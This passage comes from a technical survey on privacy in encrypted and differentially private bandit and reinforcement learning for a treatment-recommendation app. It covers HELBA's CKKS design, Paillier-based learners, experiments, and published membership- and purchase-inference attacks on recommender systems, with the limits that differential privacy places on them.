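max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 · sign(a − b)

and the final x is close to sign(a − b). HELBA goes through the treatments one by one to find the highest score, and then compares every treatment's score with it. The best treatment's score is then compared with a near copy of itself, so the result for that treatment is about ½, while the results for clearly worse treatments are about 0. With scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the phone decrypts roughly 0.5 and 0.000002.

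If two scores are almost tied, the phone may see several numbers well above 0. It accepts any treatment whose number is at least 1/(4t), which is 0.0025 for patient 100. Garcelon and colleagues proved that at least one treatment always passes this test, and that any treatment that passes has a score within about β/t of the highest. The phone can therefore choose the second-best treatment, but only when its score is very close to the highest.

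With two treatments and the worst-case step counts in the proofs, patient 130's recommendation needs about 130 multiplications in a row. The root takes 48 of them, and finding and marking the highest score takes 63. Garcelon and colleagues ran their experiment with a multiplicative depth of 100, so they presumably used fewer steps than the proofs require. Cheon and colleagues found a second polynomial that nearly halves the number of steps needed to enlarge a small difference.

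Bootstrapping, a procedure that refreshes a ciphertext so that calculations can continue, would remove the depth limit. Garcelon and colleagues avoided it because it takes so much computation.

### Updating the estimate only occasionally

The operator has to compute scores for every patient, but it does not need a new inverse every time. Checking the determinant of V, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' rule requires, would cost more under encryption than the rule saves, so HELBA uses a sum instead. For each patient since the last update, it adds xᵀAx, where A is the current approximate inverse and x is the feature vector of the treatment the patient received. Each term measures how unusual the patient was compared with the data behind A. The operator computes a new estimate when either of the following happens:

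- The sum reaches a constant C.
- The number of patients has grown by a fraction η since the last update.

Garcelon and colleagues set C = 1 and η = 0.1 in their experiment, so the operator replaces an estimate made after patient 1,000 no later than patient 1,100.

The sum limits the harm from using an old estimate. If the sum is s, the bonus computed from the old V is at most √(1 + s) times as large as it would be with the current V. At s = 1 that is a factor of about 1.4, which changes the constant in the regret but not its growth.

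Each of the two conditions can trigger only a logarithmic number of updates. Whenever the sum triggers an update, the determinant of V has grown by at least a fixed factor since the last such update. The determinant can't exceed (λ + L²T/d)^d, so the sum triggers at most on the order of d·log T updates. The second condition requires the number of patients to grow by 10% each time, which can happen at most 145 times before reaching a million. With the experiment's settings, the two conditions together allow around 200 updates for a million patients.

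### The regret theorem

With high probability, Garcelon and colleagues proved, HELBA's regret over T patients is at most of order

β·√(dT·log T) + β·log T + β·U

where U is the number of updates and β is of order √(d·log T). The first term is the regret of the ordinary learner with occasional updates. Up to logarithms it is d·√T, and the other two terms are smaller on long runs. The proof makes no assumption about the contexts, which can arrive in any order, but it does require the linear model to be correct.

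The second term comes from errors in the roots and comparisons. For patient t these errors are of order 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is only about 14. This precision is practical because the number of steps needed to reach an error of 1/t grows only with log t.

The third term comes from the approximate inverse, whose error affects every patient until the next update. When HELBA updates after t patients, it computes the inverse to a precision of order 1/t². At most about ηt patients use that inverse, and in the proof their combined error is of order (ηt)²/t² = η². Each update therefore adds about the same amount to the regret, however late it comes. This calculation is why HELBA has the second update condition, since the first alone doesn't limit how many patients share an estimate.

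The theorem's regret bound is weak for short runs. For a million patients with two features, √(dT) is about 1,400, well above the roughly 200 updates. For 130 patients, it is only 16, while the limit on updates is more than 60, so the term for the approximate inverse is the largest. One lemma in the proof also assumes λ ≥ L², a condition that the theorem's statement omits and the experiment doesn't meet (λ = 1 and L² = 30.25). Without the condition, regret grows at the same rate in T but with larger constants.

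The proof assumes that additions and multiplications of ciphertexts are exact. CKKS only approximates them, and the theorem doesn't cover how the errors build up over a long chain of operations. *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (2025) does analyze encryption errors theoretically, for an algorithm that computes a treatment policy from an encrypted model of how patients' states change.

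Garcelon and colleagues compared their √T regret with T^(3/4)/ε, the best known regret for local DP in 2021. Locally private learners have since reached √T/ε when contexts come from a fixed distribution, but encryption still avoids the factor 1/ε. Encryption instead adds computing time, and the experiment took more than 20 hours for 130 patients.

### One secret key for everybody

The operator can add two ciphertexts only if both phones encrypted under the same key. V and u combine everyone's data, so the basic version gives everyone the same pair of keys.

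A single patient who gives the operator the secret key therefore exposes every patient's data. The operator could also get the key by having an employee sign up for the app. The security argument excludes both cases by assuming that the patients, like the operator, are honest-but-curious.

Anybody with the app can also decrypt another patient's messages if they intercept them, for example on a shared wireless network. The phones therefore need a second, ordinary layer of encryption on their connection to the server.

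The third party has to be trustworthy for as long as the app runs, because it must keep the secret key to give to new patients. If the operator shares its ciphertexts with the third party, the third party can read every record.

Patients who want keys of their own can use key switching, which converts ciphertexts from one key to another. In Garcelon and colleagues' version it works as follows:

1. The third party sends the patient's phone a common public key.
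2. The phone combines this key with its own secret key, encrypts the result under its own public key and sends it to the operator.
3. The operator uses the result to put the common encryption inside the patient's own encryption, so that the data have two layers.
4. The phone removes the outer layer with its own secret key and returns the inner one, which is under the common key.

The operator can now add the data to everyone else's, and a patient who leaks a personal key exposes only the data encrypted under that key. But a phone can get both benefits for new data by encrypting it under the common public key. Recommendations are harder to handle, because the operator computes them under the common key and the patient has to read them. Converting a recommendation to the patient's key requires help from whoever holds the common secret key. If the third party holds it, the third party and the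 operator can still decrypt everything together, and the third party has to be available whenever a patient needs a recommendation.

### What the updates reveal

HELBA lets the operator learn when to update. The operator computes an encrypted comparison between the sum and C but can't read the result, so it asks the patient's phone to decrypt it. The patient shouldn't learn the result either, because it depends on other people's data, so the operator first adds a random mask to the encrypted result. The phone decrypts the masked number, which looks completely random, and sends it back. The operator then subtracts the mask to get the result.

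The mask hides the result from the patient but not from the operator, which can learn something about a patient from it. Suppose 200 patients have taken B, none of them with diabetes, λ = 1, and the operator has just updated. If patient 201 gets B and has no diabetes, they add 0.005 to the sum. If they have diabetes, they add 1.005, and with C = 1 the operator has to update immediately. The second condition would not require an update until patient 220, so the operator can tell from an update after patient 201 that this patient was very different from the others. An operator that knows how rare diabetes is among its users could guess that the patient has it.

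The comparison gives the operator a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the sum, not just a yes or no. When the sum is close enough to C that this number is not near 0 or 1, the operator could invert the polynomial to estimate the sum and track how much each patient adds.

Fixing the update schedule in advance would reveal nothing about the patients, but Garcelon and colleagues rejected this because a fixed schedule cannot achieve regret of order √T with so few updates. Updating after every patient would also hide the timing, but the operator would have to invert V each time.

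Sending decrypted numbers to the operator also creates a security problem because the encryption scheme is CKKS. Akavia, Gentry and colleagues, in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, cite a result by Li and Micciancio that protocols built on CKKS are insecure when the attacker sees decrypted results, even if the attacker follows the protocol. A decrypted CKKS value contains a small error that carries information about the secret key. The mask doesn't help, because the operator chose it and can subtract it.

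HELBA's update check meets this condition in every round. Only the stronger guessing game, IND-CPA^D, covers such decryptions. Akavia and Vald (2021) report in *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption* that Li and Micciancio's attack fails against schemes with exact arithmetic. Most of HELBA would work with a different scheme, but the masking would have to change because Garcelon and colleagues designed it for CKKS.

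### An operator that does not follow the protocol

A dishonest operator could use the update check to read any record. Instead of the masked comparison, it could send patient 102's phone one of patient 101's encrypted features, with a mask added. Because both patients have the same secret key, the phone would decrypt the number and return it, and the operator would subtract the mask. The phone cannot detect this, because a genuine request also decrypts to a random-looking number.

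The problem is less severe if phones return only encrypted answers. Garcelon and colleagues describe such a variant for inverting the matrix V. The operator multiplies the encrypted V by a random invertible matrix N and sends the product to a phone. The phone decrypts VN, inverts it and returns the encrypted inverse. The operator multiplies that by N to get the encrypted V⁻¹. This replaces the long chain of steps with two multiplications.

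Akavia and colleagues studied protocols of this type, in which a client decrypts something for the server, computes on it and sends back an encrypted result. They showed that passing the usual guessing game is not enough to protect the client from a server that breaks the rules, by building an encryption scheme that passes but lets such a server recover the client's data with a single request. They designed the scheme to fail, so its failure is little evidence against the schemes in use. For BGV and B/FV, two common schemes with exact arithmetic, they proved that such protocols are safe after a small change to how the evaluation keys are generated. Their guarantee covers a client who owns all the data, whereas in the treatment app, the phone that helps the operator would be decrypting a matrix built from other patients' records.

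## Experiments that measured accuracy and computing time

The proofs for HELBA include a count of multiplications but no running times. Garcelon and colleagues timed HELBA on a small problem with two actions and two features. It took 20 hours and 39 minutes for 130 patients, or about 9.5 minutes per patient. Other encrypted learners run much faster, mostly because they hide less. Learners that add noise take almost no extra time but earn less reward.

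### HELBA's 130 patients

Garcelon and colleagues ran a simulation with four contexts drawn at random and noisy rewards. They encrypted all contexts and rewards with CKKS, using a multiplicative depth of 100 and N = 65,536. They compared HELBA with three learners that worked on unencrypted data, and averaged the regret over 25 runs. One learner refits its estimate after every patient, another only when the determinant of V has grown enough, and the third only when HELBA's sum reaches its limit.

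These two learners refitted about 11 times on average, and their regret was close to that of the learner that refits every time. HELBA updated about 20 times and had slightly higher regret, which Garcelon and colleagues attribute to its approximations and infrequent updates.

The run is too short to test the regret theorem. At T = 130 patients, T^0.6 is only 1.6 times √T, and different constants in the two regret rates could easily hide that gap.

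HELBA may also have been less secure than intended. Garcelon and colleagues report 128-bit security, but for a given N, a larger modulus (the number that limits the size of a ciphertext's coefficients) makes the encryption easier to break. *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2021) lists the default 128-bit settings of Microsoft's encryption library SEAL, which use a modulus of 219 bits at N = 8,192 and 441 bits at N = 16,384. If the secure size keeps doubling with N, it is about 1,760 bits at HELBA's N of 65,536. HELBA's modulus had 4,982 bits, so 128-bit security would have required N = 262,144, and every operation would have taken at least four times as long.

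The settings also determine how much data the phones must send. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials with N coefficients each, so a fresh HELBA ciphertext takes up about 82 megabytes. Even if a whole feature vector fits into one ciphertext, the phone has to send four ciphertexts per patient, or about 330 megabytes. It sends one for each of the two treatments, one for the reward and one for the chosen treatment's features. The 9.5 minutes probably don't include the time needed to send this data, since the experiment used no real phones.

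Garcelon and colleagues used a September 2020 release of the PALISADE encryption library, so their result does not measure what current software can do. The same computation would have to run about 570 times faster to recommend a treatment within a second. They expected better matrix multiplication and faster encryption schemes to speed it up.

### Bandits with Paillier encryption

Paillier encryption is much simpler than CKKS. Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their messages, and raising a ciphertext to a known exponent multiplies its message by that exponent. Paillier can't multiply two encrypted numbers or compare them. Ciucanu and colleagues therefore divided the work between several servers, one of which holds the secret key but doesn't receive enough information to interpret what it decrypts.

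*Secure Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ciucanu, Lafourcade and colleagues, 2019) studies a task in which the learner has a fixed number of trials to find the best action, and only the final choice counts. Its example is a company that owns many old customer surveys and charges smaller companies to use them.

Their learner, successive rejects, divides the trials into phases and drops the action with the lowest total reward after each phase. With four actions and a budget of 500 trials, it tries each action 79 times and drops one. It then brings the other three up to 105 trials each and drops another. Finally, it brings the last two up to 157 trials each and selects the one with the higher total reward.

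Three kinds of server run the encrypted version:

- The controller manages the phases. It knows which action drops out each time, and so the final ranking, but it can't read the totals.
- Each phase has its own reward server, which adds new rewards to the encrypted totals. It knows which actions are left and what it adds, but not the totals from other phases.
- The comparison server has the secret key. It decrypts the totals in a random order and reports the position of the lowest, without knowing which action that is.

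Ciucanu and colleagues ran unencrypted and encrypted versions of the learner on a laptop, with 5 to 15 actions, 100,000 to 400,000 trials and 2048-bit keys. The unencrypted version took tens of milliseconds and the encrypted one tens of seconds, about a thousand times as long. Both chose the same action.

The encrypted version's running time hardly changed with the number of trials because the servers simulated the rewards. They drew random numbers around an encrypted average for each action, so a reward server could add a whole phase's rewards to a total in one step. The treatment app could not do this because each patient's phone would have to encrypt its own outcome, and the number of encryptions would grow with the number of patients.

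*Secure Cumulative Reward Maximization in Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Ciucanu, Delabrouille and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to a linear learner with an upper confidence bound. It needs only two servers. The main server has the features of every action and the learner's choice in each round, so it can store V, invert it and compute the uncertainty bonuses without encryption. Only the weights θ and the rewards are secret, so u, the estimate θ̂ and the scores stay encrypted. V⁻¹ can still be multiplied by u because Paillier allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied by known ones.

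The main server shuffles the encrypted scores and sends them to the second server, which decrypts them and returns the position of the highest. Because the scores are shuffled, the second server cannot match them to actions.

Ciucanu and colleagues tested this learner on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by 943 people. With 15 films to choose from, 3 features, 1,000 rounds and 1024-bit keys, the encrypted learner took 115 seconds and the unencrypted learner took less than one second. Both made the same choices and earned the same total reward. Each round required 15 decryptions and about 60 additions and 60 multiplications on ciphertexts. Spreading the slowest steps over up to six processor cores reduced the time considerably.

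Each round took 0.115 seconds, about 5,000 times less than HELBA's, and the 15 encrypted scores sent in each round take up less than 4 kilobytes. But in the treatment app, the main server would see whether each patient has diabetes and which treatment they get, both of which HELBA hides. The two servers also must not cooperate, because the second server's key can decrypt everything that the main server stores.

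Neither protocol changes what the choices reveal, since the encrypted learners choose exactly as the unencrypted ones do.

### Encrypted reinforcement learning

Value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the total reward to expect from each state a patient can be in. It adds the immediate reward of each treatment to the expected value of the next state and keeps the highest sum. It repeats this for all states until the values settle. Each repetition requires a comparison, which takes a long chain of multiplications under CKKS.

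In Suh and Tanaka's 2021 design, the server computes the result for each treatment under encryption. The client then decrypts the results, picks the highest and encrypts it again for the next repetition.

CKKS adds a small error to each result, so Suh and Tanaka also worked out how far these errors can build up. If each result is off by at most e, the final values are off by at most e/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor, the weight given to the value of the next state. With g = 0.9, the final error is at most ten times e. Picking the highest of several values does not raise this limit, because the error in the result is no larger than the largest error among those values.

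Suh and Tanaka then tested three learners that update one value at a time, using a grid of 36 squares with up to nine moves from each. The encrypted learners' values stayed very close to those of an unencrypted copy run alongside. For one update of the simplest learner, the client encrypts five numbers, which the server combines with a few multiplications. The client could do those multiplications itself in much less time than the encryption takes, so the arrangement saves it no work. At the settings they used, the five ciphertexts come to about 2.2 megabytes per update. They acknowledged that these examples did not really need a cloud server, and hoped to apply the method to larger problems.

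Their later work removes the comparison by changing the problem. Suh and Tanaka (2025), in *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, charge the learner a penalty for departing from a default policy, such as choosing treatments at random. They count costs instead of rewards, so the learner looks for the lowest total. With the penalty, the lowest achievable cost from a state has a formula:

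V = −τ·log( Σ b(a)·e^(−q(a)/τ) )

Here b(a) is the default probability of treatment a, q(a) is its cost plus the lowest achievable cost from the next state, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is a smooth version of the minimum. Suppose two treatments have total costs of 1 and 2, and the default gives each a probability of 0.5. The minimum is 1, but with τ = 1 the formula gives 1.38, and the best policy chooses the cheaper treatment 73% of the time. With τ = 0.1 the formula gives 1.07, and the best policy nearly always chooses the cheaper treatment.

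The formula still contains a logarithm, but this disappears if the learner works with Z = e^(−V/τ) instead of V. Each update then takes the form

Z′ = AZ + w

where the client computes the matrix A and the vector w once and encrypts them. The server needs only additions and multiplications.

This approach requires each treatment to lead to one certain next state. The treatment app does not meet that condition, because a drug that helps 70% of patients leads to a different state for the other 30%. Grid worlds do meet it, and Suh and Tanaka used one with 81 squares. Across 5,000 simulated walks, an encrypted learner that updates Z after every step converged to values close to the exact solution.

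The experiments in *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* timed the formula Z′ = AZ + w. The client sends A and w once, and the server performs 50 updates in a row, using bootstrapping to refresh the ciphertext after each one. The problems had three or seven unknown values:

| Unknown values | N | Average time per update | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
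| 3 | 128 | 8 seconds | 0.06% |
| 7 | 128 | 32 seconds | 0.13% |
| 3 | 256 | 42 seconds | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 34 minutes | 0.43% |

In the slowest case, solving three linear equations with three unknowns would take about 28 hours for 50 updates. The encryption would still not be secure, because the modulus had 64 bits and, by the same rule as for SEAL's defaults, 128-bit security would need N = 4,096. The paper leaves the choice of secure settings to later work.

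But the times probably depend more on the program than on the method. The computation took 49 times as long at N = 1,024 as at N = 256, while standard algorithms for multiplying polynomials take only about five times as long when N quadruples. The paper's code includes its own implementation of CKKS, which was probably far slower than an optimised library.

### Simulations of private bandits

Central DP needs very little computation in a simple bandit. Azize and colleagues simulated a million rounds with five actions, using batches that double in size. Their two learners add one noise value per full batch, or at most about 100 random draws in the whole run.

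The experiments compared the two new learners with three earlier private learners on four problems, at several values of ε, with every run repeated 20 times. The new learners had the lowest regret on every problem and at every value of ε, in some cases by a factor of about 10. Besides keeping all past rewards, they use a smaller bonus for uncertainty, which contains log t where two of the earlier learners need about 3·log t.

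In one problem, the best action succeeds 75% of the time and the other four 70%. In another, the success rates are spread out between 75% and 25%. Azize and colleagues' lower bound says roughly how much regret the best possible private learner would have on each. The table gives the bound's leading term for a million rounds, which is a calculation and not a simulation result:

| Success rates | No privacy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.1 |
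|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, and four at 70% | 432 | 432 | 683 |
| 75%, 62.5%, 50%, 37.5%, 25% | 98 | 247 | 576 |

Choosing at random would lose about 40,000 successes in the first problem and 250,000 in the second, and even the private learners avoid nearly all of that loss. Noise increases regret by a larger factor when the actions are easy to tell apart, as the bounds for simple bandits imply. Setting ε = 0.25 adds almost no regret in the first problem but multiplies it by 2.5 in the second.

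### Privacy from sampling

Malekzadeh, Athanasakis and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Bandits* (2020), tested a system that gets its privacy from random sampling instead of added noise. It works as follows:

1. Each phone runs its own learner for its own user.
2. After a few interactions, the phone tosses a coin. On heads, it sends a report with the action, the reward and a code for the context. The code says only which group of similar contexts the user's context belongs to.
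3. A shuffler on secure hardware removes identifying details, mixes the reports and deletes those whose code appears fewer than 10 times.
4. The server trains a shared model on the remaining reports, and new phones start from this model instead of from nothing.

If p is the probability that a phone sends a report, the privacy loss for one report is

ε = ln( p·(2 − p)/(1 − p) + 1 − p )

For a coin toss, p = 0.5 and ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. A user who sends m reports has a total privacy loss of mε.

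Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the system on 43,907 videos and 28,596 texts. The learner guessed a category for each item and found out only whether the guess was right. The private system was 2.6% less accurate on the videos and 3.6% less accurate on the texts than a version in which phones share their exact contexts. Phones that shared nothing did worse than both, although they caught up somewhat as they collected more data.

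On a set of online advertising data, the private system's rate of successful recommendations was 0.0025 higher than that of the version with exact contexts. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that grouping the contexts helped, because a learner with 32 or 128 possible contexts needs to explore less than one with ten separate numbers. If so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy on accuracy, because the two versions differ in both sampling and grouping. Grouping may also have made up for some of the accuracy that sampling lost on the videos and texts. A third version with grouped contexts but no sampling would separate the two effects.

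The advertising result is also weak evidence about clicks. The learner earned a reward when it picked the advertisement category recorded in the data, so the experiment measured how well it matched past advertisements, not how users would have reacted to different ones.

The δ in these experiments is also uncertain, because it falls exponentially with the number of people who share a code, at a rate that depends on an unspecified constant c. With groups of 10 and p = 0.5, δ is e^(−2.5c). The advertising experiment had 3,000 users, and δ would be below 1 in 3,000 only if c were more than about 3. Malekzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were small and that δ can be too large when there are too few users for the number of codes.

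Halving p to 0.25 reduces ε to 0.29 but also halves the number of reports. Malekzadeh and colleagues estimate that the system would then need 100,000 users to perform as well as it did with 50,000.

### Time against regret

The encryption time per patient stays about the same as the number of patients grows. HELBA would take 18 years to process a million patients, even if its time per patient did not increase. The Paillier learner would need about 32 hours, mostly spread over the patients' visits, which is acceptable for an app that runs for months.

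Noise costs less per patient as the app grows. Suppose the operator adds Laplace noise once to the number of recoveries among n patients on a drug. The noise in the success rate has a standard deviation of √2/(εn), while chance alone gives a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√n. The two are equal when

n = 8/ε²

The noise is the larger source of error with fewer than 128 patients per drug at ε = 0.25, 800 at ε = 0.1, or 80,000 at ε = 0.01. With many more patients, the noise hardly matters.

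With 130 patients split evenly between two drugs and ε = 0.25, the privacy noise in each success rate has a standard deviation of 0.087, compared with 0.062 from chance alone. If A helps 70% of patients and B helps 50%, the noise makes it considerably harder to identify the better drug. For so small a trial, HELBA's 9.5 minutes per patient could be the smaller drawback, if patients can wait and their phones can send 330 megabytes. With a million patients at the same ε, the noise is negligible and HELBA is unusable.

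Encryption had little or no effect on accuracy in these experiments. The learners that used Paillier encryption lost no accuracy, the encrypted value iteration was off by less than half a percent, and HELBA's regret was slightly higher than that of its unencrypted counterparts.

### What small problems leave out

Two features are very few for a medical app, and encrypted computation gets much slower as features are added. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications, while multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices takes 8,000. HELBA needs dozens of matrix products for each new estimate. CKKS can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and multiply them at once, which would reduce the difference, but a test with two features can't show by how much.

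Many of the test problems were also easier than real ones. In the simulations of private bandits, each option's success rate never changed. The grid worlds had fixed rules and at most 81 squares. The video and text data contained the right answers for every item, so Malekzadeh and colleagues could score any guess, which is impossible in a health app. Patients using a real app also ignore advice, report late or stop using the app, and an encrypted learner that needs a patient's phone for decryption may be delayed because the phone is switched off.

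## Attacks that use only the learner's visible outputs

Encrypting the stored statistics does not hide what the recommendations reveal, and researchers have used recommendations on real websites to learn about individual users.

### Purchases inferred from public lists

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) attacked the lists that websites publish, such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". A shop computes these lists from all its customers' purchases, and each update reflects hundreds or thousands of them.

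The attacker starts with items that the target is known to own, for example because the target has reviewed them, and regularly checks the public lists for those items. If the same new item appears or climbs in several of the lists at once, the attacker infers that the target has just bought it. The purchase changes the output, as the tenth patient's outcome did in the earlier example, but here the attacker does not need to know everyone else's data, because few other customers own the same combination of items.

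Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on Hunch (which asked users multiple-choice questions and recommended things based on the answers), the book site LibraryThing and the music site Last.fm. They also simulated a film recommender with 10,000 users from a set of Netflix ratings.

| System | What the attacker knew | What the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | 15 answers from each of 5 volunteers | A third of their secret answers, with no errors |
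| LibraryThing | 200 books owned by each of 3 very active users | 58 guesses per user with 50% correct, or 6 with 90% correct |
| Last.fm | The 500 most-played tracks of each of 9 users | For one user, 27 correct guesses at 51% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Simulated film recommender | A random half of each user's ratings | 4.5% of one month's ratings, at 90% accuracy |

The attack detects what a person did rather than predicting what similar people would do. On simulated Hunch users, it got 74% of the secret answers right, while a predictor using the same published statistics got 34%. It works best for obscure items, where one purchase changes the list most. Large sites are safer, and Calandrino and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 460,000 Netflix users because the attack would have worked poorly on the full set.

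An attacker who can create accounts can learn more. Some recommenders find the k users most similar to a customer and suggest what those users bought. Suppose the attacker knows eight of the target's purchases and creates k fake customers with exactly those eight. Each fake customer's k nearest neighbours are then very probably the other fakes and the target. If so, any other item the site recommends to a fake customer must be one the target bought.

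Calandrino and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on hiding users' records from the recommender itself gives little protection against these attacks. They considered a differentially private version of the recommender an open problem, because the site publishes a list for every item. Adding one book to a library of 200 changes 200 counts of how often two books occur together, so under pure DP the noise on each count must be 200 times as large as for a single count. The treatment app has far fewer totals to protect.

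### Whether the system used a person's data

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. The answer can itself be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data has the same disease.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who sees the ordered list of items recommended to the target and knows the target's past purchases or ratings. The attacker represents each item as a list of numbers, then compares the average of the recommended items with the average of the items in the target's history. A small difference suggests that the recommender learned from that history. To decide how small the difference must be, the attacker builds an imitation of the recommender, knowing which users are in its training data, and trains a classifier on its results.

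The experiments used music ratings from Amazon, listening data from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens, with three recommendation methods. The attack's success was measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker knew the recommendation method and had similar data, the AUC was between 0.775 and 0.998. When the attacker had to guess the method, it ranged from 0.494, no better than chance, to 0.976. Shorter recommendation lists also made the attack less accurate. In one case, cutting the list from 100 items to 20 reduced the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764.

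*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not require building an imitation of the recommender. The attacker opens an empty account and records what the site recommends to it, usually popular items. If the target's recommendations are closer to the target's own history than to these items, the attack labels the target a member. The attacker still needs the target's history and some public ratings to describe the items.

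The tests covered MovieLens, Amazon beauty products and the Taiwanese supermarket data set Ta-feng, with five recommenders for each. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 99% and was above 80% in 10 of the 15 cases. In one MovieLens case, the attack identified 99.9% of members and wrongly flagged 3.3% of non-members. The attack took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for the 2021 attack.

Both studies gave non-members the most popular items, which makes the attack easier. If a non-member's list is identical to the empty account's list, the distance between them is zero and the attack can't flag that person by mistake. This may be why the false alarm rate was zero on two of the three data sets. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern recommenders can personalise lists for non-members too. The treatment app personalises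 its output for every patient, since it uses each patient's context whether or not it later learns from that patient. The success rates above are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack on the app would do.

He et al. also describe attacks on single interactions, which can reveal more, such as that somebody received treatment for HIV rather than only that they use a health service. An accurate membership test can also recover unknown data. An attacker who knows everything in Alice's record except whether she recovered can test both versions to see which one was in the data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives a general proof of this kind, in which the attacker tests a whole set of candidate records. If the set is large, the test has to be very accurate, because a false-alarm rate of 3.3% would produce about 33,000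 wrong records from a million candidates.

### Attacks on trained agents and on bandits

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, studied reinforcement learning agents whose actions an attacker can observe in any situation. They trained agents to navigate 20 floor plans, each a 7-by-7 grid. The attacker knew the rules of the task and tried to recover the floor plan. The attack proposed many plans, trained an agent on each, kept the plans whose agents acted most like the real one, and combined and altered those plans to make new ones.

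The attack recovered 95.8% of the squares on average when the attacker could see the probability of each action, and 89.6% when only the chosen action was visible. Publishing the learner's probabilities therefore reveals more than publishing only its choices. In other tests, Pan and colleagues were 94% accurate at identifying which of five road surfaces a simulated car had trained on, and about 82% accurate at identifying which of six versions of a simulated robot had been used.

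These attacks recovered facts about the training environment, not about any person. The closest equivalent in the treatment app would be the treatments' success rates, which DP does not try to hide. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attack that comes closer to personal data. The attacker sees only the trained agent's behaviour and tries to determine whether particular sequences of states and actions were in the training data. The attack worked better on groups of sequences than on single ones.

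There seem to be few privacy attacks on bandits, apart from a test on a bandit run by several parties. Recent work on attacking bandits often has aims other than extracting people's data. For example, *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) shows that an attacker can steer a learner towards a chosen action by inserting a small number of fake interactions.

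Research on advertising is more relevant to contexts. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that AI models that read text and images could infer private attributes such as age and income from the ads a person had been shown, even over short periods. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) considers an advertiser who knows which group each ad targeted and who responded. The advertiser can combine many responses to infer something a user never disclosed.

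### The limit that DP puts on these attacks

DP limits every attack of this kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of members whom the attack correctly flags, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of non-members whom it flags by mistake. Under (ε, δ)-DP,

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ  and  1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Both inequalities follow directly from the definition of DP. Any attack answers "member" for some of the possible outputs and "non-member" for the rest. TPR is the probability of a "member" output when the person's data is included, and FPR is the same probability when it is not. DP limits how far these two probabilities can differ, which gives the first inequality. Applying the same limit to the "non-member" outputs gives the second.

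Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom use the treatment app, and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The insurer wrongly flags about 9 of the 900 non-users. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, it correctly flags at most 2.7% of the users, or about 3 people.

The same inequalities give a lower bound on ε for an attacked system, and a larger ε means weaker privacy. In the MovieLens case, with a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 3.3%, the second inequality implies that ε is at least 6.9 when δ = 0.

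Differential privacy limits an attack only if its guarantee covers the outputs the attack uses. Joint DP does not cover a person's own recommendations, so it does not limit the 2021 and 2024 membership attacks, which use the target's own list. It would limit an attack like that of Calandrino and colleagues, which uses the lists the site shows to other people, provided the site computes those lists privately.

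### What tests of defences found

Zhang and colleagues proposed giving non-members a random selection of popular items instead of always the most popular ones, without changing what members receive. This reduced the attack's AUC from 0.987 to 0.576 for one recommender on the Amazon music data, but only from 0.926 to 0.812 for another.

Other defences have reduced accuracy much more. According to He and colleagues, local DP made attacks on a federated recommender, where the model trains on users' devices, up to 67% less effective, but reduced recommendation accuracy by 65%. In a centralised recommender, noise that made the defence 40% effective lowered performance by 90%. Training the model to make members and non-members look alike did less damage, improving protection by up to 37.8% and lowering performance by up to 12.7%.

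He and colleagues warn that a lower measured success rate is not a formal guarantee, because it describes only the attacks that somebody tried. The 2024 experiments show that such a measurement can mislead. When the attacker did not know the recommendation method or the training data, the 2021 attack was about 50% accurate against one of the MovieLens recommenders, so the system looked safe. The simpler 2024 attack was 96.8% accurate against the same recommender.

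Calandrino made a similar point when a reader of Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011), a blog post about the attack, suggested adding a little random noise to the figures at every query. He agreed that noise would make the attack harder, but said that a cleverer attack might work anyway. Averaging defeats the reader's version. If each query adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a count, the average of 10,000 queries has an error of about 0.1, so the attacker can round it to the exact count.

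### How DP fails in practice

A system can satisfy DP and still protect nobody if ε is large. The table gives the highest TPR an attack can achieve at an FPR of 1% when δ = 0.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A real attack may do much worse than these limits, but from about ε = 5 upwards DP no longer guarantees that it will.

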